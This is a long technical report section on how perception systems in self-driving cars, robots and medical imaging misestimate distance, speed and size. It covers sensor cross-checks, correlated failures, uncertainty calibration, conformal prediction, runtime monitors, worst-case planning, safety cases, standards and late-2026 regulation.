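The reviewer should also resize the image and adjust the pixel spacing to match, which should leave every length unchanged. This test catches a common programming error, in which software resizes an image but keeps the old spacing. If the software shrinks an image from 512 to 336 pixels across, for example, this error makes it report a 31 mm lesion as 20 mm. The result looks like a typical-value error, but a prior does not cause it, and correcting the spacing fixes it. Yao and colleagues designed their prompts to avoid this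 error because VLMs differ in how they resize images.

### Cleared devices and general models

The error rates of general VLMs do not apply to cleared medical devices. All the MRI tools that Haller et al. reviewed had FDA clearance or a European CE mark for a stated use. Most of the 18 models in MedVision are general-purpose VLMs, and Yao and colleagues warn that even their own model must not be used for diagnosis or clinical decisions. Good results for a cleared reconstruction tool also do not show that a chatbot can accurately measure a screenshot of the scan.

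Cleared tools can also be unsafe when combined. Haller et al. warn that learned reconstruction slightly changes image contrast, which can bias software that measures brain volume. If a hospital switches to accelerated scans between a patient's two visits, the software may report a loss of brain tissue that did not happen. The hospital can measure this bias by scanning the same people with both methods on the same day.

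A VLM that receives only the reconstructed image, not the raw data, cannot independently check the reconstruction. If the reconstruction network has removed a lesion, the image contains no trace of it. A radiologist who doubts the image needs the unenhanced version, a different type of scan or a slower repeat scan.

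## Detecting and limiting bad estimates during operation

A radiologist who doubts an image can order another scan, but a car or robot has to detect an unreliable estimate while operating, often within a second or two. The best safeguard is an independent physical measurement, because it can replace a wrong value with a right one. Where no such measurement exists, the system can at least report how uncertain its estimate is. A *runtime monitor* can also check estimates during operation and trigger a safer action when they look unreliable. The planner has to handle any remaining uncertainty by choosing an action that is safe over a range of possible values.

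### Comparing independent measurements

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) reviews the different weaknesses of cameras, lidar and radar. Glare and bad weather degrade camera images, while fog, rain and light-absorbing surfaces weaken lidar's return signal. Radar works well in bad weather, but signals that bounce off several surfaces can create "ghost" objects.

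A cross-check compares two estimates of the same quantity and raises an alarm if noise can't explain the difference:

|estimate 1 − estimate 2| > k × √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two errors, and k, often set to 3, controls the sensitivity. In the example of the 1.10 m tall child, the camera system estimates a distance of 25 m, but the true distance is 16.2 m. If the camera's σ is 2 m and the lidar's is 3 cm, the 8.8 m difference is 4.4 times the expected spread, so the check raises an alarm. A 1.40 m tall child placed at 25 m would really be 20.6 m away. That difference is only 2.2 times the spread, so the check raises no alarm, although the car would hit the child at 5 km/h. The alarm limit should therefore depend on the error budget as well as the noise. The car in this example needs 20.7 m to stop, so any lidar distance below that should trigger braking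 regardless of the camera's estimate.

The check also needs a second sensor that measures the same quantity. If the e-bike from the earlier example rides straight towards the car at 40 km/h, the radar reading contradicts a camera estimate of 22.4 km/h. If the e-bike crosses at a right angle, the radar can't reveal the error because it doesn't measure sideways motion.

When two sensors disagree, their readings alone don't show which one is wrong. The system can compare them with a third sensor, or the planner can act on the more dangerous value. Many systems instead feed all the sensor data into one network that outputs a single estimate. Possenti and colleagues point out that this kind of fusion can compensate for a degraded sensor without identifying it. Fusion can also hide a useful disagreement. A network that gave camera and lidar equal weight would place the smaller child at 20.6 m,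 and the planner would not receive the 16.2 m measurement from one of the sensors.

### When sensors fail together

Redundant sensors are most valuable if they fail independently. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, derive an approximation for two subsystems with the same low failure rate:

joint failure rate ≈ ρ × p + p²

Here p is the failure rate of each subsystem, and ρ is the correlation between their failures, from 0 (independent) to 1 (always together). Two independent sensors that each fail once in 1,000 cases fail together once in a million. If a tenth of the failures have a shared cause (*common-cause failures*), ρ is about 0.1 and the joint rate is 0.0001 + 0.000001, or about one in 10,000, which is a hundred times the rate for independent sensors. Adding more sensors hardly reduces common-cause failures. A third sensor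 would lower the independent rate to one in a billion, but if the shared cause disables all three, the joint rate stays near one in 10,000.

Temperature changes can shift the calibration of both lidar and radar, and vibration can move any sensor on its mount. A clock error can make the system compare measurements from different moments as if they were simultaneous. Possenti and colleagues sort faults by origin into hardware, environment, calibration, software and combinations of these, and provide a toolkit with 94 routines that add such faults to recorded sensor data. An assessor could use it to add related faults to the data from two sensors at once and see whether a cross-check between them still works. The paper illustrates the faults with examples but doesn't measure how well any system detects them.

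A learned prior can also cause several sensing channels to fail together. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues that combining camera, lidar and radar into one sensing channel gives overlapping views that are not independent. It instead considers a car with separate channels, one of which could drive the car safely using only radar and lidar.

Using separate networks does not guarantee that their errors are independent. Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters or everyday objects. When both networks learned from the same images, the correlation between their errors was 0.71 to 0.74. With separate training images it was still 0.57 to 0.66, and changing a network's architecture made almost no difference. At a correlation of 0.6, two networks that each fail once in 1,000 cases fail together about once in 1,700, so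 the second adds very little protection. To imitate different sensors, the researchers also used views of three-dimensional digits from different directions. This reduced the correlation further, but not to the level that independence requires. They caution that these results do not transfer directly to camera, lidar and radar, which differ much more than two views of a digit.

Proving independence also takes a lot of data. To claim a joint failure rate of one in a million, a manufacturer would have to show that the correlation is no larger than about 0.001. According to the formula from Gottschalk and colleagues, this requires roughly 3 to 14 million paired observations, about as many as testing the whole system directly.

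### The dispute over camera-only driving

Tesla uses only cameras, so its cars cannot check camera estimates against lidar or radar. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, called lidar "a fool's errand" in 2019 because he considers such sensors expensive and unnecessary (Fortune, 2025). According to Jalopnik, he said Tesla switched off the radar in existing cars because the cameras had become so good that radar lowered the signal-to-noise ratio. He added that humans also drive with their eyes. In 2025 he claimed that lidar and radar "reduce safety due to sensor contention" (Electrek, 2025), which happens when the sensors disagree and the software has to choose between them. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads AI at Tesla, said in February 2026 that self-driving is "not a sensor problem, it's an AI problem" and that cameras already capture enough information (Finviz, 2026).

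Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues, by contrast, that cameras are not enough for safe driverless operation at scale. The company's sixth-generation system has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars (Waymo, 2024). Its co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov accepts that cameras alone are reasonable for driver assistance, or for roughly matching human performance. For full autonomy, he argues that weak sensing makes safety improvements level off "way too early", as quoted in Slashdot's *Waymo CEO Explains Why Camera-Only Self-Driving Falls Short*.

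Tesla and Waymo are both defending designs they have already built. Waymo presents its mileage as proof, but its article does not compare its fleet with a camera-only one. Engineers have been more divided or more careful than the public statements suggest. Electrek reports that Tesla's engineers tried to persuade Musk to keep radar. Fortune reports that Srikanth Thirumalai of Waymo declined to say whether camera-only driving was unsafe and said that a statistical comparison was impossible without comparable safety metrics.

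Musk is right that contention between sensors is a design problem, since a false radar return can make a car brake when nothing is there. But a disagreement also reveals that at least one sensor is wrong, and removing one of them leaves the other's errors undetected. The comparison with human eyes suggests that cameras could support roughly human-level driving if the software were as good as a brain, but it doesn't show that current software is that good.

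In daylight, several cameras on a moving car usually record enough information to work out distances. In fog, glare or darkness, some of that information is missing, and even a better network can only fill the gap with a prior. Musk recently named detecting objects in low light as one of the main obstacles to longer night hours for Tesla's robotaxis, according to DonanımHaber's *Elon Musk'tan robotaksi itirafı*.

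Crash statistics are so far weak evidence of how safely camera-based systems drive without human supervision. Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) gives Tesla's figure of 5.1 to 5.7 million miles between major collisions with FSD switched on. Manually driven Teslas with safety features such as automatic emergency braking had one about every 2.1 million miles. The difference favors FSD, but a human supervised every FSD mile, and drivers may switch the system on mainly where driving is easy.

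The case for a range sensor is stronger for atypical objects than for driving in general. Lidar measures 16.2 m to the child regardless of the child's height. A camera system can reduce its error by using the point where the child's feet touch the road or the rate at which the child's image grows, but each method can fail in its own way.

### Predicted uncertainty and ensembles

When a second measurement is missing, a network can report how far off its estimate might be. Developers often train it to output two numbers, an estimate and a standard deviation σ, with a penalty such as

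penalty = error² / (2σ²) + ln σ

The penalty is high when σ is small and the error is large, but a large σ always adds some penalty too. The average penalty is lowest when σ matches the typical size of the error in cases that look similar.

Hirose, Taguchi and colleagues trained a network on driving video, without measured distances, to output a mean and a standard deviation of distance for every pixel (*Variational Monocular Depth Estimation for Reliability Prediction*, 2020). The predicted uncertainty grew with distance and, relative to distance, was high for pedestrians, bicycles and thin objects such as poles. A planner could use a map of this uncertainty to ignore or double-check the least reliable areas.

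However, this σ describes the errors the network made in training. *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (2025) separates two kinds of uncertainty. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from sensor noise or an ambiguous scene and remains however much data the developer collects. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned. A network that has never seen an e-bike has learned aleatoric uncertainty from ordinary cyclists and outputs the same narrow margin for the e-bike.

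Developers use an *ensemble* to try to reveal the second kind. They train several networks with different starting values or different data and treat the spread of the answers as a measure of doubt. The networks may give very different answers on unfamiliar input, but they can also agree on a wrong answer because they share a prior. If five networks have all learned that cyclists ride at about 18 km/h, they might estimate 21, 22, 22, 23 and 24 km/h for an e-bike travelling at 40 km/h.

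Experiments by Gottschalk and colleagues suggest that such agreement can be most misleading when the networks are confident. They sorted test images by how certain two networks were. The correlation between the networks' errors was 0.99 to 1.0 on the eighth of the images where they were most certain, compared with 0.23 to 0.45 where they were least certain. The confident answers probably included few errors, but when one network made a confident error, the other nearly always made one too.

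A tester can check whether stated uncertainties are calibrated by counting how often the true value falls within them. If errors are bell-shaped, about 68% of true values should lie within one standard deviation (σ) of the estimate and 95% within two. If only 50% lie within one σ, the developer can multiply every σ by a constant that brings the share up to 68%. This corrects the uncertainties on average but doesn't change which cases are rated more uncertain than others, so a network that is overconfident only about e-bikes remains overconfident about them. The tester should therefore repeat the count for each group of objects that matters.

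### Conformal prediction and its limit

*Conformal prediction* turns any estimate into an interval with a guaranteed hit rate, without assuming bell-shaped errors. To obtain 90% intervals for the speed of cyclists, a developer can proceed as follows:

1. Collect cases that the network didn't see in training and whose true values are known, such as 999 cyclists whom a roadside device has timed.
2. Calculate the score |true speed − estimated speed| for each cyclist.
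3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position 0.9 × (999 + 1) = 900. Call this value q.
4. In operation, report the estimate ± q.

If the next cyclist comes from the same mix of traffic, their score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 positions among the others, so it has a 90% chance of being no larger than q. This guarantee holds even if the network is poor, but q will then be large.

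The 90% is an average over all cyclists, though. Suppose 5% of them ride e-bikes at exactly 40 km/h, and the network shrinks its estimates as in the earlier example. Then q is 6.9 km/h. The intervals contain the true speed of 94.7% of ordinary cyclists and of practically no e-bikes:

0.95 × 94.7% + 0.05 × 0% = 90%

The guarantee holds, but an e-bike that the network estimates at 22.4 km/h gets an interval of 15.5 to 29.3 km/h, which is far below its real speed.

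Raising the coverage target to 99% increases q to about 18.9 km/h, enough to cover four in five e-bikes. But the same margin applies to every cyclist, so the interval for someone riding at an estimated 18 km/h runs from stationary to 37 km/h.

The developer can also calibrate separately for e-bikes. This takes at least nine e-bikes for 90% coverage and 99 for 99% coverage, and in practice more, because q is unstable with so few cases. For e-bikes alone, the 90% value of q is 19.7 km/h, and the interval around 22.4 km/h now includes 40 km/h. But the system has to recognise an e-bike during operation to use the e-bike interval. If the motor is hidden in the frame, the system will use the interval for ordinary bicycles.

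The guarantee also stops holding when the mix of traffic changes, for example at night, in another city or after a few years of growing e-bike sales. Computing power is less of an obstacle. *Learnable Conformal Prediction* describes a version that ran on a small mobile robot whose computer used less than 30 watts, and notes that conformal prediction can be added to existing models.

### Unfamiliar input and impossible motion

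Even without knowing the right value, a monitor can look for signs that an estimate is wrong. Physical limits are a good first check because they do not depend on training data. If a cyclist's estimated speed jumps from 22.4 to 40 km/h within a tenth of a second, the implied acceleration is about 49 m/s², five times that of gravity, so at least one of the estimates must be wrong.

The same idea can reveal a wrong assumed size. A camera system that assumes a height of 1.70 m overestimates every distance to a 1.10 m child by a factor of 1.55. As the car approaches at 50 km/h, the estimated distance shrinks at 77 km/h, as if the child were running towards it at 27 km/h. A monitor that knows the car's own speed can reject this as implausible for a small child who appears in the image to be standing still. A child 1.40 m tall would seem to approach at 11 km/h, which is an ordinary running speed,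 so the estimate would pass the check.

Sudden changes in how an object is classified are another warning sign. In the Tempe crash, a monitor could have treated the repeated reclassification as evidence that the software could not reliably identify the object, and slowed the car.

*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) applies rules of this kind to the output of a perception network. It reports that its monitor caught 29 of 31 failures that the network had not signalled and raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios. Because these samples are small, the true detection rate could be as low as 79%, and the paper puts the upper limit for false alarms at 3.6% of scenarios. At that limit, a city trip with 50 such scenarios would produce almost two false alarms on average. The initial rules focused on the confidence and consistency of detections. A typical-value error can be both confident and consistent,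 so these rules would miss it.

Another kind of monitor learns what normal data look like. An *autoencoder* is a network that compresses its input, then reconstructs it. After training on ordinary data, it reconstructs unfamiliar data badly, so a large reconstruction error serves as an alarm. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) combines a monitor for unfamiliar scenes with one that compares different perception models. According to its initial evaluation, which was qualitative and gives no error rates, the system detected new objects and unusual behaviour of known ones.

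*EvoEye* (2026) tests a monitor for Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, in the simulator CARLA. Twenty times a second, the monitor's network uses messages from Apollo's perception, prediction, planning and control software to estimate the risk of a collision within three seconds. The test runs covered a highway where other cars cut in and an intersection without protected turns. For comparison, the researchers trained an autoencoder on the same messages. They set each monitor's threshold so that it would wrongly flag about 5% or 1% of safe readings.

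| Monitor and target | Highway: 25 collisions | Highway: 50 safe runs | Intersection: 99 collisions | Intersection: 33 safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *EvoEye*, 5% | 25 flagged | 42 flagged | 98 flagged | 26 flagged |
| *EvoEye*, 1% | 21 | 30 | 64 | 4 |
| Autoencoder, 5% | 24 | 50 | 82 | 32 |
| Autoencoder, 1% | 13 | 43 | 50 | 13 |

(The counts of safe runs follow from the precision and recall in the paper.)

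At 20 readings a second, a false-alarm rate of 5% produces one false alarm per second on average. On the highway, *EvoEye* therefore flagged 84% of the safe runs, and the autoencoder flagged all of them. Requiring three alarms in a row reduced the number of safe runs *EvoEye* flagged only from 42 to 39.

Some of the monitor's 25 highway detections may have been luck. It raised alarms in most safe runs too, and half of its first warnings came at least 4.2 seconds before the collision, outside the three-second window it was trained to predict. *EvoEye* makes this objection to a competing method, but it also applies to its own highway result. The monitor was still clearly better than the autoencoder on single readings, flagging 49% of the dangerous ones compared with 11%.

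The intersection result is more useful because the median warning came 2.8 seconds before impact, and a car at 50 km/h needs about 2.5 seconds to stop. A simple rule based on time to collision gave only 1.1 seconds of warning. But three quarters of the test runs at the intersection ended in a collision, a far higher rate than in real traffic. If one crossing in 10,000 led to a collision, a monitor with *EvoEye*'s stricter setting would raise about 1,900 false alarms for each correct one. The results also come from recorded runs in which the monitor could not brake, so they don't show how many collisions it would have prevented or how many its false alarms would have caused.

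The investigation of Tesla's visibility warnings also concerns timing. In its July 2026 letter, NHTSA asks Tesla to report three delays separately: from when the obstruction comes into view until the system recognises it, from recognition until the alert, and from the alert until the system switches off. An assessor can ask any manufacturer for the same figures and add the driver's reaction time.

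The more fundamental weakness is that these monitors detect only unusual appearance or behaviour. An e-bike with a hidden motor looks like an ordinary bicycle, and a carton filled with sand looks like a carton of milk. If the system has not measured the unusual property, the input appears familiar and the monitor raises no alarm.

### Planning for the worst plausible value

A planner can protect against an unnoticed error by checking whether its action would still be safe if the estimate were wrong. Suppose a car needs 3.5 seconds to turn across a cycle lane, and an e-bike is 30 m away. At the estimated speed of 22.4 km/h, the e-bike would arrive in 4.8 seconds, so the car can turn. At 29.3 km/h, the top of the 90% conformal interval, it would arrive in 3.7 seconds, so the car still turns. The check fails in this case because the e-bike is travelling at about 40 km/h, above the interval,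 and arrives after 2.7 seconds.

The worst plausible value must therefore be based on what is physically possible, unless a measurement rules that value out. The fastest class of e-bike in the European Union assists its rider up to 45 km/h. At that speed it would arrive in 2.4 seconds, so a planner using this limit would wait. Choosing this limit is still a judgement, since a racing cyclist can go faster downhill.

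Waiting for a larger gap delays the car, and better measurements reduce that delay. The table shows how large a gap the car needs before it turns in front of an ordinary cyclist riding at 18 km/h. In the middle rows, the measured speed is 18 km/h and the car allows for speeds up to two standard deviations higher.

| What the car knows about the rider's speed | Highest plausible speed | Gap needed |
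|---|---|---|
| Only the 45 km/h limit | 45 km/h | 44 m |
| A measurement with σ = 8 km/h | 34 km/h | 33 m |
| A measurement with σ = 2 km/h | 22 km/h | 21 m |
| The exact speed | 18 km/h | 18 m |

On a busy cycle lane, a car that requires a 44 m gap may never turn. With the more accurate sensor, it needs a gap only about 4 m longer than it would with perfect knowledge. It still waits for the e-bike, because with a reading of 40 km/h the true speed could plausibly be 44 km/h.

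The planner can often slow the car instead of stopping it. A car may estimate that a pedestrian is 25 m away when the pedestrian is really a child 16.2 m away. It can stop in that distance from 43 km/h but not from 50 km/h. Slowing by 7 km/h whenever a pedestrian of uncertain height is near the road would therefore prevent this collision and hardly disturb the traffic behind.

Stopping isn't a safe fallback everywhere, as two fatal freeway crashes show. TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* describes two cars that came to a complete stop before the impacts. Nobody has established why they stopped, so a false detection is only one possibility. On a freeway, a gradual slowdown, a larger gap or a move to the hard shoulder may be safer. Fear of false alarms can also lead developers to make cars brake too late, as when Uber programmed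 its test cars to wait a second before emergency braking.

A designer has to weigh perception errors by their consequences. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) propose measures for this in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*. When the system detects an object that does not exist, they calculate how much speed the car would lose by reacting to it. When the system misses a real object, they calculate how hard the car would have to brake or how sharply it would have to steer to avoid it. On two public driving datasets, 65% to 93% of errors fell below the thresholds they chose for a critical error, so a monitor that reacted to every error would mostly react to ones that were not critical. Kaul and colleagues note that the measures help to find important failures but can't replace tests in which the car responds to the errors.

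Waymo uses a separate safety system to check every path that its driving software proposes. This system compares the path with physical limits and traffic laws, and can block a path that risks a collision. Waymo does not say how often the system intervenes, or whether the system uses its own estimates of distance and speed. If it received the same speed estimate of 22.4 km/h as the main software, it would approve the same turn. Waymo also uses a VLM to interpret unusual scenes, such as a police officer directing traffic, but considers VLMs too slow for real-time control and, on their own, too weak in spatial awareness.

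Household robots can usually be more cautious than cars, because slowing down doesn't risk a rear-end collision. A robot unsure of a carton's weight can move slowly and confirm the load by touch in a low test lift, which takes a few seconds. Hospital measurement software has an even easier fallback, which is to give no answer. A data-consistency check can't show whether a lesion is missing, but the software can report a range for every size and refer the case to a radiologist for manual measurement whenever that range crosses a treatment threshold. A kidney tumour estimated at 36 mm, with a plausible range of 31 to 41 mm, would be referred because the range includes 40 mm, the boundary between two stages.

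## Building and judging the safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Developers often use one to support the decision about whether a system's sensors, monitors and planning rules together make it safe enough to use. The argument starts with a broad claim, such as "the vehicle does not hit pedestrians", and splits it into narrower claims until a calculation or test result can support each one. Many developers draw the argument as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which has different shapes for claims, reasoning and evidence.

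### One argument from top to bottom

Suppose a company wants to run a driverless delivery vehicle, 4 m long, at up to 30 km/h on residential streets. A child on a kick scooter comes down a driveway towards the road at 12 km/h. A parked car hides the scooter, so the perception system may treat the child as walking at about 5 km/h, as with the e-scooter rider described earlier. The hazard is that the system predicts the child will reach the road later than they actually do, so the vehicle drives on and hits them.

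The claim "the vehicle reliably detects children" would not cover this hazard, because the vehicle has detected the child. The hazard depends on how fast the child is moving towards the vehicle's path, so the company has to work out how far off the vehicle's estimate of that speed can safely be.

Suppose the vehicle is 20 m from the point where the paths cross, and the child is 8 m from the vehicle's path. The front of the vehicle reaches that point in 2.4 seconds, just as the child does, and the rear clears it after 2.9 seconds. The planner drives on only if the child's predicted time to reach the path is at least 4 seconds, which means an estimated speed of 7.2 km/h or less. Driving on is safe if the child is slower than 10 km/h, so the error budget is an underestimate of 10 − 7.2 = 2.8 km/h. The system must therefore never estimate 7.2 km/h or less for a child moving at 10 km/h or more.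 The company has to repeat the calculation for other positions and speeds and keep the strictest result.

A requirement on the child's position alone would not be enough. *The missing link* (2021), which presents an argument template for perception components, cites a requirement that a system locate pedestrians to within 50 cm. If the vehicle calculates speed from two positions measured half a second apart, and they are off by 50 cm in opposite directions, the speed is wrong by 2 m/s (7.2 km/h). Both positions would meet the requirement, but the child on the scooter would appear to be moving at walking speed.

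The company then has to show that the vehicle measures the child's speed. With a lidar distance error of 3 cm, two positions half a second apart give a speed error of about 0.3 km/h. Radar helps less because the child moves mostly across its line of sight, so it measures only 4.5 of the 12 km/h. Software that treated this reading as the full speed would classify the child as walking. But a child walking at 5 km/h would produce a reading of only 1.9 km/h, so software that accounts for direction can use the radar reading to detect the error.

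The case also needs an intervention test, because the final estimate may not follow the sensor data even when the sensors are good. The company can take a recorded drive with a walking child and shift the lidar points so that the child moves at 10 km/h. If the system shrinks its estimates towards 5 km/h, its response slope must be above (7.2 − 5) / (10 − 5) = 0.44 to keep the estimate above 7.2 km/h, and higher still to allow for noise.

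For the atypical cases, the company can pull child-sized dummies of several heights on scooters across a test track at several speeds, with and without a parked car blocking the vehicle's view. It should record the vehicle's estimates of the dummy's speed as well as whether the vehicle stopped. A vehicle that slowed because of the parked car would pass without having measured the dummy's speed, and might fail when a hedge hides the scooter instead.

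The claim about runtime safeguards needs a time limit. With the reaction time and braking assumed in the driving examples, the vehicle needs 9.1 m to stop from 30 km/h. After the first wrong decision, it has 10.9 m, or 1.3 seconds, in which a corrected estimate would still prevent the collision. A monitor that takes two seconds to notice the error is too slow to support the claim. The vehicle could slow to 20 km/h wherever parked cars hide a driveway, which would reduce its stopping distance to 5 m.

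After release, the company can recalculate each child's speed from the full series of lidar positions and compare it with the estimate the vehicle used at the time. It should count every underestimate that exceeds the budget, including those where the child turned away and nothing happened. The recalculation must not use the same learned model, which could repeat the error and hide it. The safety case should also state in advance what the company will do if the count rises, such as limiting the fleet to 20 km/h until it finds the cause.

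### How much a clean test record proves

The upper bound of about 3/n, used earlier for Uber's trips on the Tempe route, also applies to tests. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of passing n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

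Suppose one in 1,000 of the children that the vehicle meets is on a hidden scooter, and the system fails to handle each of these cases but handles all the others. On average, it passes 99.9% of randomly drawn tests. It has a 37% chance of passing 1,000 tests without a failure, and a 5% chance of passing 3,000, because there is that much chance that none of the tests includes a hidden scooter.

Hidden scooters therefore need a separate quota of tests and a separate bound on the failure rate. If the vehicle passes 300 such tests without a failure, its failure rate in this group is at most about 1%, again at 95% confidence. With random draws, the company would need about 300,000 encounters to include 300 hidden scooters.

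One failure among the n trials raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n. If a company then fixes the fault, it needs a clean record on new trials to claim 3/n again, because the repair may work only for the original ones.

The trials also have to be independent. If the company tests 30 combinations of dummy, speed and location ten times each, it has 300 results. But if repeats of a combination nearly always give the same result, the evidence is worth little more than 30 trials, and the bound is close to 10%.

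If the company tests 20 atypical groups and calculates a separate 95% bound for each, the chance that at least one true rate lies above its bound can be as high as 64%. To keep that chance below 5%, the company has to use a bound of 6/n instead of 3/n, so it needs twice as many trials in every group to reach the same bound.

Even a 1% bound may be too weak. If the fleet meets a child on a hidden scooter in this position 1,000 times a year, a 1% failure rate means ten failures a year. To show that the rate is below one failure in ten years, the company would need 30,000 clean trials, which is hardly practical with physical dummies. Simulation can provide that many trials, but they count as evidence only if the company shows that the simulator reproduces what the real sensors would record. The company could instead rely more on the physics of the lidar measurement, add a second safeguard that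 it can show fails largely independently of the first, or keep the vehicles off streets near schools when children are travelling.

### What the frameworks ask for

ISO 26262, the long-established standard for electronics in road vehicles, deals with faults such as a broken sensor or a programming error. The scooter example involves no such fault, so it falls under ISO 21448, published in 2022, which covers harm that occurs even though every component works as designed. Developers who follow it look for the conditions that trigger such harm and reduce both the known dangerous scenarios and the undiscovered ones. The hidden scooter is a triggering condition, and the weakness it exposes is the reliance on a typical walking speed. Developers would miss the error if they didn't think of hidden scooters and none appeared during test drives.

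ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds a process for AI components in road vehicles. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), developers should derive the AI's safety requirements from sources such as the range of inputs it has to handle, an analysis of how it could fail, and weaknesses that appear in operation. A typical-value error could enter through the range of inputs if developers list "child on foot" and "child on scooter" but not a scooter rider who looks like a pedestrian.

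The standard also applies to AI that estimates physical quantities elsewhere in a car. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) uses it with ISO 26262 for a model that estimates a battery's remaining charge. The case study leaves out ISO 21448 because a battery estimator has no complex sensors. Developers of a delivery vehicle would need all three.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticizes ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that someone has already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. It argues that nobody has done this for cars that drive themselves but can ask a person to take over. In the scooter example, the company could use the standard to help show that the error stays below 2.8 km/h, but it would have to find that figure first. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) argues that ISO/PAS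 8800 and ISO 21448 are both incomplete for large language models in vehicles, partly because a slow answer can delay steering. This matters if the vehicle uses a VLM to interpret a scene.

UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020 for products that operate without human supervision, makes the safety case its central requirement. It lists topics the case must address, including perception, and pitfalls that developers often overlook, but it does not set pass/fail thresholds. It also calls for an independent assessment and for *safety performance indicators*, measurements that show during operation whether a claim in the case still holds. One such indicator would be the number of times a system underestimates speed by more than 2.8 km/h. A company that tracked only collisions and hard braking would miss this error until it caused harm.

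AMLAS, a method from the University of York, covers only the learned component. Its six stages run from defining the component's role and safety requirements, through data, training and verification, to deployment. For the delivery vehicle, the developers would have to show that the data include enough partly hidden scooter riders, then check the speed limit on those riders. According to the *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), the method takes the whole system's safety requirements as its input. If those requirements cover only pedestrian detection, developers can complete all six stages without examining speed.

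*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to the learned component of SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system, and is one of the few complete public safety cases for a perception component. The process produces 34 items of evidence, even though SMIRK is only a simulator-based demonstrator tested under deliberately simple conditions. The paper is a good model for documenting a safety argument, but it can't show that such an argument holds on a real street.

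*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) criticises AMLAS for concentrating on the development phase. This gap matters for typical-value errors because the mix of road users can change after release, as it did when e-scooters became common. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) cites published safety case frameworks from Waymo and from Aurora, a developer of driverless trucks. These show how the companies organise their arguments, but outsiders would need the underlying test results to judge how well a car estimates speed.

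### Legal duties in late 2026

Of the three uses, medical devices have the most explicit duties on measurement error.

| Rule | Status | Evidence on estimation error |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 on automated driving | Adopted in June 2026 | Developer sets the limits and defends them to an authority |
| US federal law on automated driving | No specific safety standard yet | None required before sale |
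| ISO 13482 for service robots | Revision in the approval phase in mid-2026 | Developer sets the limits in a risk assessment |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Developer sets the limits in a risk assessment |
| FDA guidance on quantitative imaging | Final since 2022, not binding | Asks for systematic and random error |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | In force | Requires sufficient accuracy and stated limits |
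| EU AI Act | Main duties for medical AI apply from 2 August 2028 | Requires declared accuracy |

The UN adopted its automated driving rules in two versions. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, which are expected to include EU members and Japan. The United States, China and Canada belong to a second agreement, under which each country decides whether to turn a similar text into national law. A country can decline if it explains why in writing, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists goods vehicles among those the binding version covers, so that version could apply to the delivery vehicle.

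Reports differ on when the global rules for self-driving vehicles take effect. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that they were expected to take effect within about a month, but a UN official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* (2026) expected January 2027. The later date is more plausible for the binding version, because countries have six months to object to a new regulation.

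Manufacturers will have to submit a safety case, allow audits of how they manage safety, show that their simulators are credible, and monitor their vehicles after release. The rules rely on this evidence more than on fixed tests with pass marks. Manufacturers must demonstrate that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, draft guidance lets them explain how they apply this comparison and does not favour any one method. The UN forum may adopt the guidance in March 2027. An authority could therefore ask how accurately the delivery vehicle estimates a child's speed, but it would have no official error limit to compare the answer with.

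In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA mostly intervenes after a defect appears. On 26 June 2026, the agency withdrew its proposal for a voluntary programme to evaluate automated vehicles, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026) reports that a month later the agency announced a three-year, $5 million project to gather data for the first performance standards. It also exempted Zoox from parts of eight existing standards. Those standards cover equipment such as wipers, mirrors and brakes, so even full compliance would not have shown how well a car judges speed. The agency was also considering an exemption for a driverless delivery vehicle from Robomart, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags*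 (2026).

US companies must report certain crashes, and in March NHTSA (2026) asked for permission to extend this requirement for three more years with simpler forms. These reports would not include a near miss, such as one in which a child turned away at the last moment. A bill from May 2026 would go further for driverless trucks by requiring a safety case. FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework* lists the skills the case would have to cover, including detecting vulnerable road users, but a truck could meet that requirement and still misjudge how fast those road users are moving.

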